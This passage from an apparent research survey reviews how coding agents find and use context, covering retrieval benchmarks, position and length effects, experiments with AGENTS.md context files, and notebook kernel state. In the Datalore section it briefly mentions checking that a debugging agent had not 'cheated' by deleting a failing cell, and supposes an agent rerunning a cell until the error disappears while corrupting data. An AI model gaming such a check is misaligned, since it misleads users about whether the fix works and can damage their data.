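- In 80, it is a reviewer's comment on one file, and the search has to find the other files needed to act on the comment.
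- In 101, it is the output of a failed test, and the search has to find the source file at fault.
- In 58, it is an edit to one file, and the search has to find the other files that the edit affects.
- In the remaining 82, the repository contains no relevant file, and the search should return nothing.

In many of these samples, the needed file has little in common with the request. For example, the output of a failed test includes the names of the test and some nearby symbols, but often not the code that caused the failure. A search method that follows links between files placed 84% of the files at fault in its top 20 results. The smaller of two leading embedding models placed 51%, although it was the best method for finding tests. No method was best on all four tasks. Overall, the larger embedding model performed best, placing 70% of the needed files in its top 20 but only 36% in its top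 five.

Qin and Xie also recorded what agents did on 287 of the samples. OpenAI's Codex never touched a needed file in 27% of them with GPT-5.4 and 29% with GPT-5.5. A simpler agent with GPT-5.4-mini touched none in 35%. When the agents did reach a needed file, it was typically by their second or third step, so they seem to have either found the right area quickly or given up.

A small follow-up experiment supports this explanation. On 45 samples, an agent with GPT-5.5 reached a needed file 51% of the time when it started with no files, 73% when it was given a few random irrelevant files, and 80% when it was given a few files from a keyword search. The irrelevant files can't have contained the answer, but they prompted the agent to search more, raising its tool calls from 3.7 to 8.5 per sample. Each figure comes from a single run per sample, so the difference between 73% and 80% means little.

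The logs also bear on the dispute over whether agents still need an index, because the index and the agent each found files that the other missed. In 17% of the samples, the larger embedding model's top 20 included a needed file that Codex with GPT-5.4 never looked at. In another 10%, Codex looked at a needed file that the top 20 lacked. The comparison favors the index, because Codex looked at only about six files per sample.

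Keyword search also had trouble with some of the samples that have no right answer. In 32 of these samples, Qin and Xie paired an issue with the wrong repository, and a keyword search with a cutoff for weak matches correctly returned nothing every time. The other 50 were genuine issues whose cause was outside the repository, such as a fault in somebody else's library, and the same search correctly returned nothing for only 34% of them. A stricter cutoff didn't solve the problem, because it also threw away too many good results. An agent might do better, since it can open a file and see that it's irrelevant, but this part of the benchmark tested only search tools.

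An agent that finds the right file still has a lot of searching to do. The median needed file in this benchmark has 515 lines, while the relevant passage is typically 27 lines long. In *SWE-Explore*, a June 2026 benchmark of 848 issues, modern methods were already good at finding the right files, and the best ones differed mainly in how many of the right lines they covered.

### Code that agents open and then leave out

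The usage drop in ContextBench measures how much of the needed code an agent opens but omits from its final list. If an agent opens 80 needed lines and lists only 60 of them, it has omitted 20 of the 80, a drop of 0.25. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 omitted a little under a fifth of the needed code they opened, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 omitted more than two-fifths.

If the drop applies to lines, dividing each model's line recall by the share it kept gives an estimate of how much of the needed code it had opened. The estimate is rough because averages over many tasks don't divide exactly. It is between 71% and 74% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Devstral 2, and about 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Devstral 2 apparently opened about as much of the needed code as the two stronger models and then left more of it out.

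Newer models show the same pattern more strongly. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in September on 111 code changes that had introduced security flaws. Each model received the change and the repository, explored freely, and wrote a report citing its evidence. The models opened between 73% and 92% of the needed code, measured in blocks, but cited only 9% to 36%. GPT-5.5 opened the least (73%) and cited the most (36%), while Qwen3-Coder-Next opened 86% and cited 13%. Only 9% to 21% of the blocks the models opened were needed.

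The models did best on the code that introduced the flaw, most of which was in the change they were shown. On average they cited 62% of it. They cited only 24% of the definitions and settings elsewhere in the project that the changed code depended on. In the shopping cart example, `invoice.py` would be in the second group.

Both benchmarks show that models leave out relevant code when they report their evidence, but the models may have used code they didn't cite. Someone who fixes a bug after reading ten files might name only three of them if asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited just 14% of the needed code and still recognized 75% of the changes as harmful, while Kimi K3 cited 36% and recognized 56%. The recognition rates are a weak test, because every change in the set was harmful and a model that always said so would have scored 100%. It is harder to establish whether models also fail to use relevant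 code when writing their own, which requires experiments that vary what the context contains.

### Position and length

Models use a mechanism called attention to weigh the tokens in their context, and they don't weigh every position equally. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came first or last and considerably worse when it was in the middle. According to later work summarized in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), tokens at either end attract extra attention regardless of their meaning.

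This effect has mostly disappeared in large models, at least for simple questions in English. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 documents and five positions for the answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions, and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by 6.8.

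Position can still matter a lot when the buried text is the task itself. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems, each placed in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of other text. Kimi K2.5 solved 40% of the problems, and MiMo-v2-Flash solved 22%. When a second copy of the problem was added at the end, all nine models tested came within four points of their scores for a problem placed only at the end. A request typed halfway through a long coding session may be similarly buried under search results and test output, so repeating it could help.

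Length is a separate problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by between 14% and 85% as the input grew, even though they could retrieve all the relevant information. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question, a position that should have helped. The researchers suggest asking the model to recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which in effect turns a long task into a short one.

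Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, ran a harsher test on code, putting the right files into a 64,000-token context and having the model write a fix in one go. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5-nano solved none. Both are small models, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest ones. They also found that successful agent runs typically stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. That may be because long contexts cause failures, but hard tasks also take more reading and fail more often for other reasons.

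### Does finding more of the right code get more tasks solved?

In ContextBench, the four models rank in the same order by file recall as by tasks solved. This could mean that finding the right files is what limits how many tasks a model solves, or that better models are better at everything, and four models are too few to tell which. Across the five scaffolds, which all used GPT-5, the pattern is weaker for files and unclear for lines.

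The annotators derived the gold context from one accepted fix, so an agent that solved the problem another way might need different code and lose marks for reading it. To check this, ContextBench took 82 tasks that each had two working fixes and traced the necessary code separately for each fix. The two sets of code overlapped almost completely, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.95 (the measure that early Copilot used to compare snippets). This suggests that small variations between fixes matter little, but the paired fixes were functionally equivalent, so the check is weaker evidence about fixes that take a very different approach.

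Fixes that work but change different lines from the accepted fix seem to be common. *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared where agents made edits with where the accepted fix made them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the right file in 52% of 376 tasks and the right lines in only 12%, yet it solved 20%, so at least some of its successful fixes must have changed other lines. Line-level scores based on a single fix therefore probably make agents look somewhat worse than they are.

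Ablation experiments are a stronger test of cause. In *Beyond Localization* (2026), researchers told three bug-fixing systems where the fix belonged. Out of 300 tasks, Agentless went from solving 84 to 121, KGCompass from 88 to 129, and ExpeRepair from 98 to 117. Looking in the wrong place had clearly caused some of their failures, but all three still failed on more than half the tasks. Li and colleagues found a larger effect in their security benchmark. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27% of attempts when it saw only the code change, and in 75% when it also had the gold context.

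Supplying the right files or improving search doesn't always help an agent. In a test described in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro stopped 69% of Linux kernel crashes when given the correct files and 75% when it searched for itself. Slightly more of its repairs were equivalent to the developers' own when it was given the files (17% against 15%). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of work on very large company projects, in which a new search tool tripled precision in the top ten results and more than doubled recall, but task outcomes did not improve.

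Higher file recall can lower the number of tasks a model solves when space is limited. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) gave models 12 pieces of code per task and no way to look up more. One setting allowed only one piece per file, so the model saw parts of about 12 files, including a file that needed changing in 88% of tasks. The other allowed several pieces per file, so the model saw more of each of about five files, including one that needed changing in 81% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 39% of 500 tasks with the first setting and 47% with the second. File recall counts any piece of the right file as a success, but that piece may not include the lines that need fixing.

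*Skip the Compressor* (2026) also found an advantage for depth. Given the same amount of context on 300 issues, models solved more with a few whole files than with retrieved fragments or files that software had shortened by cutting less important text. Cutting text hurt partly because a fix has to quote the original code exactly. Compression may be safer once someone has picked the right files. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), compressed versions of the right files worked about as well as whole ones on 70 tasks and took up less than a third of the space.

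Most of these experiments gave the model one chance to write a fix from a fixed selection of code, whereas an agent can retrieve more code. Adkins and Trapaidze no longer detected a difference between the two settings when they let agents open any file.

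## Do written project instructions help? Experiments with context files

Some of what developers know about a project isn't in its code, so searching the code won't find it. For example, the online shop's team knows not to copy the old `report.py`, because they plan to delete it in January. Teams write such things down in context files. The usual ones are AGENTS.md, an open format that several agents read, and CLAUDE.md, which is Claude Code's format.

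Here is a short invented AGENTS.md for the shop, with a note on whether an agent could have worked out each line alone.

| Line in AGENTS.md | Could the agent find this out alone? |
|---|---|
| `cart.py` adds up carts. `invoice.py` prepares invoices. | Yes, by opening the files |
| Round each line with `normalize_amount` before adding. | Yes, if it opens `invoice.py` |
| Start commit messages with the ticket number. | Probably, from earlier commits |
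| Run `pytest tests/cart`. The full suite takes 25 minutes. | The command, yes. The time, only by waiting |
| Don't copy `report.py`. We delete it in January. | No |
| Never change the rounding on old invoices. The tax office has copies. | No |

The agent receives these lines differently from code. Claude Code inserts the file near the start of the conversation, with a note that the instructions override the model's default behavior, while code arrives only when the agent opens a file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives this difference as one reason agents follow outdated instructions even when the code contradicts them. If someone renames `normalize_amount`, the second line becomes false, but the agent still receives it as an instruction.

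An agent may also never receive the file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads `AGENTS.md` only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` or similar file. If a developer adds a private `CLAUDE.local.md`, Claude Code therefore stops reading the team's `AGENTS.md` without warning.

### What real files contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories and labeled a sample of 332 by hand. Of these, about 76% covered testing, 71% coding style and other implementation details, 68% the program's structure, and 63% how to build and run it. Only about 15% mentioned security, and about as many mentioned performance. The files tend to grow, because a typical edit adds far more words than it deletes.

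A year later, Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26% of them. 74% of the individual instructions came without a reason, and only about 11% of the projects with such files cited an incident or other evidence for any instruction. This omission matters because reasons for past decisions are among the hardest things to recover from code.

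About a third of the projects' instructions also had traces of a generator, a tool, text shared with other projects, or an AI-assisted first commit. A file that an agent wrote after reading the repository probably contains little that the next agent couldn't find there itself, unless a developer supplied the missing facts.

### The largest experiment

In an ablation experiment on a context file, researchers restore a project to its state just before a known change, ask an agent to make that change, and then repeat the task with the file deleted. Comparing each task with itself keeps a few unusually hard tasks from distorting the result. But a model's results vary from one run to the next, so the experiment needs many tasks or repeated runs.

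Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 issues from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had a context file from its developers. The researchers therefore built a second set, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that did have developer-written context files. Each agent attempted every task both without a context file and with one generated by the agent's own setup command. On CTXBENCH, each agent also attempted every task with the developers' file. The table shows the share of tasks in which the finished code passed all the tests.

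| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, machine-written | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, machine-written | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

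On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, while the machine-written ones lowered it by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and two points on CTXBENCH. Chance could easily explain any of these differences. If the developers' files had no effect, a gap of 2.4 points or more would turn up about one time in five. But the data also don't rule out a gain of several points, which many teams would value. The developers' files beat the machine-written ones by about four points, and chance is a less likely explanation for that gap (p = 0.038).

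The files had a clearer effect on cost. Machine-written files made the average task 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files added about 19%. The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. When the researchers cut the section on testing from GPT-5.2's machine-written files, the cost of a CTXBENCH task fell from 47 to 37 cents, and the success rate hardly changed.

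Agents took about as many steps to reach the code that needed changing with a context file as without one, even though many of the files describe the project's folders. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with a file. It kept searching for the file and rereading it, although the text was already in its context.

### Always loaded or fetched on demand

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether the way agents receive project instructions makes a difference. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times with no project instructions, three times with the whole AGENTS.md always loaded, and three times with a folder of topic files it could open when needed.

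Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no instructions and 56% with either the full AGENTS.md or the topic files. Codex passed 59% with no instructions, 57% with the full file, and 53% with the topic files. For two of the three projects, the topic files held roughly 10 and 18 times as much text as the AGENTS.md, so differences between the two could come from the amount of information or the way it was delivered.

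A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a file makes no difference, because small studies often miss real differences. Khatri therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within a chosen margin, the largest difference that would count as negligible. Every interval fell within 10 percentage points of zero for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

Those margins are generous, since a 10-point gain would easily justify an afternoon spent writing instructions. Khatri also calculated that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect even a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Most of the tasks either passed every time or failed every time across all three conditions, so a file could have made a visible difference in only a few.

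Khatri judged that four near-misses came from weak design or faulty reasoning, and that more facts about the project would not have fixed them. In one, the task required code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. In a further 36 runs on two of these tasks, project instructions never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

Instructions did change how Claude Code worked on one project, a compiler named opshin, whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file loaded, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per run, down from 3.7 with no instructions, and the average run took 34 minutes instead of 45. Correctness did not measurably change. These results come from five tasks at most, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment, so the finding needs to be replicated.

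### The study that found savings

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues reported in January 2026 that context files save time (*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*). They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small changes from 10 projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the model's median output fell by 17%. They didn't test whether the code worked, but they inspected 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

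These results conflict with the higher costs in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment partly because the two groups measured different things. Output is a small share of what a model processes. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, the median input was roughly 120,000 tokens per task and rose slightly when the file was present, although the mean fell. The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines, and projects whose files described their structure and conventions. On changes that small, skipping a few searches may save more work than any extra testing adds.

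A context file can make an agent faster if it contains a warning about slow tests, or slower if it contains an instruction to test thoroughly. Neither will help the agent solve more tasks if its real difficulty is with the programming.

### Conventions that tests don't check

Defenders of context files can fairly object that these experiments measured the wrong thing. If an agent working on the online shop leaves the ticket number out of a commit message, every test still passes. An AGENTS.md that got the agent to include the number would be useful, but it would not raise the success rates in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments or in Khatri's.

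The best support for this reply is *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* by Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), who turned the contributor guidelines of 12 projects into 823 automatic checks. Some of the rules are impossible to guess from general good practice. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one.

Four models, each in two scaffolds, then worked on 500 tasks. In one condition, the prompt gave the web address of the guidelines and told the agent to read them. In the other, a file in the agent's working environment listed the rules. With the local file, agents followed about 66% of the applicable rules, up from 57%, while the share of tasks solved changed by no more than two percentage points for any model. Compliance improved most where an agent would otherwise have had to guess. In the simpler scaffold, compliance with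 commit conventions rose from 60% to 87%, but compliance with programming style rules, which models already follow well, rose only from 84% to 85%.

This was close to a test with and without instructions, since only 13% of runs in the first condition retrieved any text from the guidelines. The local file listed the same rules that the checks enforced, so a real AGENTS.md would probably help less. Even with this file, agents broke about a third of the rules that applied.

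In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added an invented rule to the end of the context files for 86 CTXBENCH tasks. It told agents to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function they wrote or changed. The study used a strict standard, counting a session as compliant only if every affected function had the comment. Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the wording. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 72% of sessions when the rule was a direct command, but in only 17% when it began with "Never". Two open-weight models running in Qwen Code stayed below 21% with every wording. An agent could not have discovered the rule elsewhere and would hardly add the comment by accident, so nearly all of this compliance must come from the file.

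Agents also seem to follow instructions inconsistently in ordinary projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 instructions against commits that agents made while the instructions were in force. For 54% of the instructions, the agents complied in every relevant commit, and for 37% they complied in none. These figures are rough because only 71% of the checking scripts in a sample worked as intended and the typical instruction had only three relevant commits. The study also had no comparison without the context file, and agents may have complied with many of the instructions anyway.

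When a program can check a rule, such as one about formatting, an automatic check that rejects violations is safer than a sentence in AGENTS.md. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that without such checks, an agent may miss an instruction without anyone noticing. Judging how much conformity matters to the maintainers who review the code requires expert review.

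### Private and poorly documented projects

Public projects may also be a poor place to look for the benefit of context files. Most already have a README (an introductory document) and often a guide for contributors, and the model may have seen both in training. Gloaguen and colleagues tested part of this idea by deleting the documentation and example code from the CTXBENCH projects after generating the context files. For the three agents they tested this way, machine-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' own. This suggests that the files had mostly repeated documentation the agent could read for itself. However, the gain was small, and deleting a public project's documentation doesn't remove what the model learned about the project in training.

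Company code is a better test. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, describes private knowledge as essential for fixing companies' software and largely missing from public benchmarks. METR's randomised trial of experienced developers also suggests that unwritten project knowledge is an obstacle for AI tools. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system in use at the software company SAP that collects lessons from developers' work, with their approval, and supplies them to later agents. The lessons cover topics such as in-house programming languages, local conventions and recent fixes. As of July 2026, Dhanyamraju and Raghav were still evaluating whether the system improves the agents' work.

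A decisive experiment would use private projects with little documentation and, by Khatri's calculation, at least 120 tasks. It would compare four conditions: no file, a file of facts the agent could find for itself, a file of facts it could not find, and a file containing both. The researchers would run tests, record costs, and ask the projects' maintainers to judge each change without knowing which condition produced it.

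If giving an agent facts it can't find itself raised either test success or acceptance by ten points, teams with private code should write those facts down, whatever the public benchmarks show. If neither measure changed, even on tasks that depend on those facts, the main reason to use context files would be to save time, for example by running a slow test suite less often. If the file of facts the agent can find itself added nothing, teams could delete the folder descriptions and keep the warning about `report.py`.

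## Notebooks: tests of whether assistants use the live state of a program

An agent that searches a project's files can miss one it needs, or read it and fail to use it. In a notebook, an agent could read every cell, use them all sensibly and still write the wrong code, because the notebook file doesn't show the kernel's current state.

### A price rise that ran twice

Suppose an analyst at the online shop is preparing a 20% price rise in a notebook and does the following:

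1. Runs `prices = pd.read_csv("prices.csv")`, which loads the price list. A box of chocolates costs $10.
2. Runs `fee = 0.50`, which sets a packing fee.
3. Runs `prices["price"] = prices["price"] * 1.2`, which raises every price by 20%.
4. Runs the price cell again.
5. Deletes the cell with the fee.

Anyone who reads the two remaining cells from top to bottom will conclude that the chocolates now cost $12, a rise of 20%. In the kernel they cost 10 × 1.2 × 1.2 = $14.40, a rise of 44%. The kernel still holds `fee`.

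The analyst asks an assistant to add the old prices so the website can show them crossed out. An assistant that reads only the file will probably write `prices["old_price"] = prices["price"] / 1.2`. This line is correct for the notebook as written and runs without an error, but it gives an old price of $12, which the shop never charged. If the analyst then asks for the packing fee, the assistant may find no `fee` in the file and add `fee = 0` as a placeholder, which overwrites the real value.

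A careful user might also run the cell twice. Wang, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRANE-LLM* that when a cell crashes partway through, the lines before the crash have already taken effect. If the price cell had a typo in its second line, the first run would raise the prices and then stop. Fixing the typo and running the cell again would raise them a second time.

Jupyter, a popular notebook program, shows a number beside each cell that gives its place in the order of runs. Running a cell again replaces its old number. The two remaining cells would have the numbers 1 and 4, so something else ran in between, but the numbers don't show what. Notebooks run out of order are common. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (Siddik, Li and Bezemer, 2025) cites a finding that about 36% of notebooks on GitHub did not run in linear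 order.

In *FlowBook*, Freund, Berger and colleagues (2026) examined 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and flagged 203 cells as unsafe to rerun or as making earlier cells unsafe to rerun. For 62% of these, rerunning cells changed a visible result. For another 21%, it changed the notebook's data but no visible result, so the error might surface only later. These figures don't measure how often analysts rerun such cells.

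### What an assistant could receive

An assistant could receive much more than the text of a notebook's cells. Each addition would reveal something different about the price list, but each has a drawback.

| Information | What it would reveal here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cell text | One rise of 20% | Little, unless the code contains secrets |
| Execution order | A gap in the numbers; a full history would show both runs | A full history grows throughout the session |
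| Saved outputs | $14.40, if the analyst displayed the prices after the second run | Can be long, out of date or confidential |
| Variable names and types | `fee` exists and is a number | Little |
| Table columns | There is a column named `price` | Little, though some names are sensitive |
| Sample values | The chocolates cost $14.40 | Takes up more context and exposes data |
| Power to run code in the kernel | Everything above, plus a comparison with `prices.csv` | Takes longer, and can change or delete data |

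An assistant that saw only names, types and columns could detect the leftover fee but not the 44% rise. Seeing a sample value of $14.40 wouldn't help unless it also knew that the chocolates used to cost $10. To detect the rise, it needs either the full history or access to both the kernel and the original file.

Running code helps an assistant only if the code runs in the analyst's own kernel. An agent that runs the notebook from a terminal normally starts a fresh process with its own variables, so it would get $12 and could reasonably report that everything is fine.

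An assistant can rarely send the whole kernel state to the model. One table in the recorded notebooks used by the Themisto benchmark has about two million rows and takes up 75 megabytes. Even printing a variable is unreliable, because some objects print all their values and others print little more than their type. Wang and colleagues therefore send a summary of only the variables that the next cell uses. For a table, the summary covers up to 20 columns and gives each column's type, its range or number of distinct values, and a few examples.

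Reading data can also change a program's state. Some objects that feed data to a machine learning model supply each item only once, so if an assistant reads ten samples, the object can't supply them again. Wang and colleagues record only descriptive details for such objects.

Live values can help an assistant find errors, but they may include customers' names or salaries. Some tools avoid most of this privacy risk by working from the code. *IntentLint* (2026), a research extension for VS Code, sends models the text of the cells, their execution order, recent outputs and the variables, with types inferred from the code, all trimmed to fit the context window. Because it takes its list of variables from the cells, it could easily miss the deleted `fee`, although a recent output might show the $14.40.

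### What data scientists asked for

In *On the Design of AI-powered Code Assistants for Notebooks*, McNutt, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed mock-ups of possible assistants to 15 data scientists at a large software company. Most had no interest in choosing which parts of the notebook the model received and wanted the assistant to do it. One wanted it "to look at everything". A few, who knew more about how the models worked, liked the idea of picking variables or cells.

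Six participants brought up a linter for notebooks, a tool that flags likely mistakes as the user works. They suggested it could warn about cells run out of order or cells with side effects. Four wanted an assistant that could use the structure of their tables to warn when a column does not exist. They also wanted it to be unobtrusive. Several disliked pop-ups, and one habitually disabled any feature meant to help.

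These are opinions about mock-ups from one company, and three of the participants had never used an AI assistant. Still, a warning about execution order would have caught the double price rise without requiring the assistant to write any code.

### Themisto: adding variables to a recorded history

Models that are given a program's live state may not use it. Grotov and Titov (2025) tested this in *Themisto* with recordings of people solving data science problems. They took four notebooks from an existing set of logs, reran 1,453 cell executions in their original order, and saved the name, size and printed form of each kernel variable after every execution.

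They chose 200 examples from these histories and set two tasks: predicting the text that a given cell would output, and predicting the code that the person would run next. Five models attempted both tasks, with and without the saved variables. The prompts already included earlier code and its outputs, so the comparison tested what the variables add to that history.

Giving the models the notebook's variables did almost nothing to improve their predictions. Without the variables, the models predicted the output exactly in 16% to 18% of cases and the next cell in 6% to 13%. With them, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 stayed within one percentage point of their earlier scores on both tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 18% to 9% on outputs and hardly changed on the next cell.

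The fall in exact matches probably overstates how much worse Claude did. Its scores dropped only slightly on two measures that give credit for similar text, from 0.38 to 0.34 and from 0.50 to 0.48. Exact matches also depend heavily on formatting. Before Grotov and Titov removed stray labels and spaces, Claude matched only 6% of outputs even without the variables.

The tasks do not fit the question well. In one example, the history shows a count for each category, and the model has to predict each category's share to six decimal places, which tests arithmetic that a real assistant could do by running the cell. The second task gives no credit for a useful next step that differs from the one the person took. The recordings also cover only two problems, and the models date from 2024. The result is therefore weak evidence about current agents, though it is good evidence that the 2024 models gained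 nothing from a long list of variables. Grotov and Titov conclude that someone has to select the relevant ones.

### JunoBench: predicting crashes before they happen

Selecting the relevant variables made a clear difference in a test on crashes. For *JunoBench*, Wang, Nilsson and colleagues (2026) collected 111 machine learning notebooks from Kaggle that crash and wrote a minimal fix for each. Twenty of the crashes come from running cells out of order. For example, rerunning a cell that deletes a column fails because the column is already gone. The other crashes involve popular libraries (collections of ready-made code). The team balanced the numbers, so they don't reflect how common each kind of crash is.

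In the team's CRANE-LLM experiment, three models received the cells that had already run, in order, and the cell that would run next. They had to predict whether that next cell would crash and, if so, why. They did this for the broken and fixed versions of every notebook, with and without the summary of the relevant variables. Each model answered five times, and the majority answer counted.

The table shows accuracy for predicting crashes alone, and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the harder task of also explaining them correctly.

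| Model | Accuracy, code only | Accuracy, with kernel summary | F1 with explanation, code only | F1 with explanation, with kernel summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.6% | 73.4% | 59.7% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 69.8% | 77.9% | 57.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 80.6% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Half of the notebooks crash, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. All three models did better with the summary than without it, although for prediction alone only Qwen's improvement was statistically significant. All three improvements were significant when the models also had to explain the crash. One researcher graded these explanations, and a second graded a sample and agreed closely.

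One notebook shows why the summary helped. A cell was about to apply a trained model to new data loaded from a file. The code didn't show how many columns the model had been trained on or how many the new data had, and GPT-5 predicted no crash from reading it. The summary listed 58 columns for the model and 53 for the new data, and with that information GPT-5 predicted the crash.

This tests the use of live state, but only partly tests the use of hidden state. The models always received the executed cells in the order they ran, which is more than a notebook file provides. Many of the crashes from out-of-order execution were therefore visible without the summary, and the summary helped less with these crashes. Most of its benefit came from facts about the data.

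The benchmark also leaves out errors that don't cause a crash, including the double price rise and most of the mistakes that lead people to publish a wrong number.

Adding documentation for the library functions used in the next cell made the average prompt 74% longer and didn't improve any model's predictions. Of the kinds of kernel information, GPT-5 gained most from actual values, while Qwen relied more on types and on the size and shape of the data.

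### Letting the agent explore

A tool can let the model inspect the notebook itself, much as coding agents search a project, instead of giving it a summary prepared in advance. In *Debug Smarter, Not Harder*, Grotov, Borzilov and colleagues (2024) describe an early agent of this kind that they built for Datalore, an online notebook service from the software company JetBrains. When a cell failed, the user could click a button to send the agent the error message and the code of the cells, but not their outputs. The agent, which used a 2023 version of GPT-4, could then create, edit and run cells, read the results and decide what to do next, for up to 15 rounds.

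Datalore already had a simpler assistant, which read the notebook's code and proposed one fix. The agent cost an average of $0.22 per error, compared with $0.09 for the simpler assistant, mainly because it sent nearly three times as much text to the model. Most of the errors the agent fixed took only one step, and few took more than three.

In a user study, 16 JetBrains employees worked on a data-filtering problem with the agent and another 16 with the simpler tool. On a five-point scale, the agent scored 4.03 for its ability to deal with errors and the simpler tool scored 3.41. Ratings of how much each tool helped productivity were almost identical (4.08 and 4.10), and so were overall usability scores. Users of the agent complained that it took too much control and worked too fast for them to follow.

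Grotov and colleagues did not measure how often the agent's fixes were right. For the cost analysis, they counted an error as fixed if the cell ran without an exception, and checked that the agent hadn't cheated, for example by deleting the cell. But an agent that edits and reruns the price cell until the error disappears could pass that test even if it had raised the prices several times. The agent also ran without a sandbox, an isolated environment that would have protected the user's data and code from such side effects.

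Access to a running kernel is now fairly common. *AI Data Analysis* (2026), a November survey of competitors to a new data analysis system, lists JetBrains, Snowflake, marimo, Hex, Deepnote and Posit among the makers of products that keep tables, variables and trained models from one request to the next. JetBrains introduced its live kernel in August. Open-source bridges can also connect agents to Jupyter kernels. With this access an agent can inspect the program's state, but it still has to decide to look at the relevant values and compare them with the right thing.

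### Longer analyses in 2026

*AI Data Analysis* also reports that the best model scored only 48.45% on *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can keep track of changing data. It turns real Kaggle notebooks into long conversations, with 2,225 requests across 68 tasks. Later requests depend on earlier results, and some ask the agent to undo a change or try an alternative. In the shop's notebook, a user might similarly raise prices by 20%, ask what would happen with 15%, and then return to the first version. The five models became much less accurate as the sessions went on. An agent can therefore lose track of an analysis even when it took part in every step, which is easier than joining a notebook that someone else has already been running.

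*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader set of skills. Its 275 tasks range from finding and loading data to training models and drawing charts, and more than half combine several stages. Agents worked on a simulated desktop with Jupyter, VS Code and a browser, and a program checked the final results. For example, it might compare a calculated correlation with the right answer.

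The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5 completed 29.8%. Three people who tried the same tasks averaged 85.1%. Claude did better on tasks with one stage (63.9%) than on those with several (51.2%).

These scores are weak evidence about the effect of access to the kernel. The agents had to work from screenshots, with or without a text description of the items on the screen, and use a mouse and keyboard. Many failures came from handling the desktop badly, a problem that an agent with direct access to files and a kernel would avoid. With the text description, Claude scored 55.8% on tasks in Jupyter and 56.9% in VS Code. Without it, Claude scored 35.7% in Jupyter and 54.0% in VS Code, so its view of the screen mattered a lot in notebooks. The leading models of December 2026 are also newer than any in the test.

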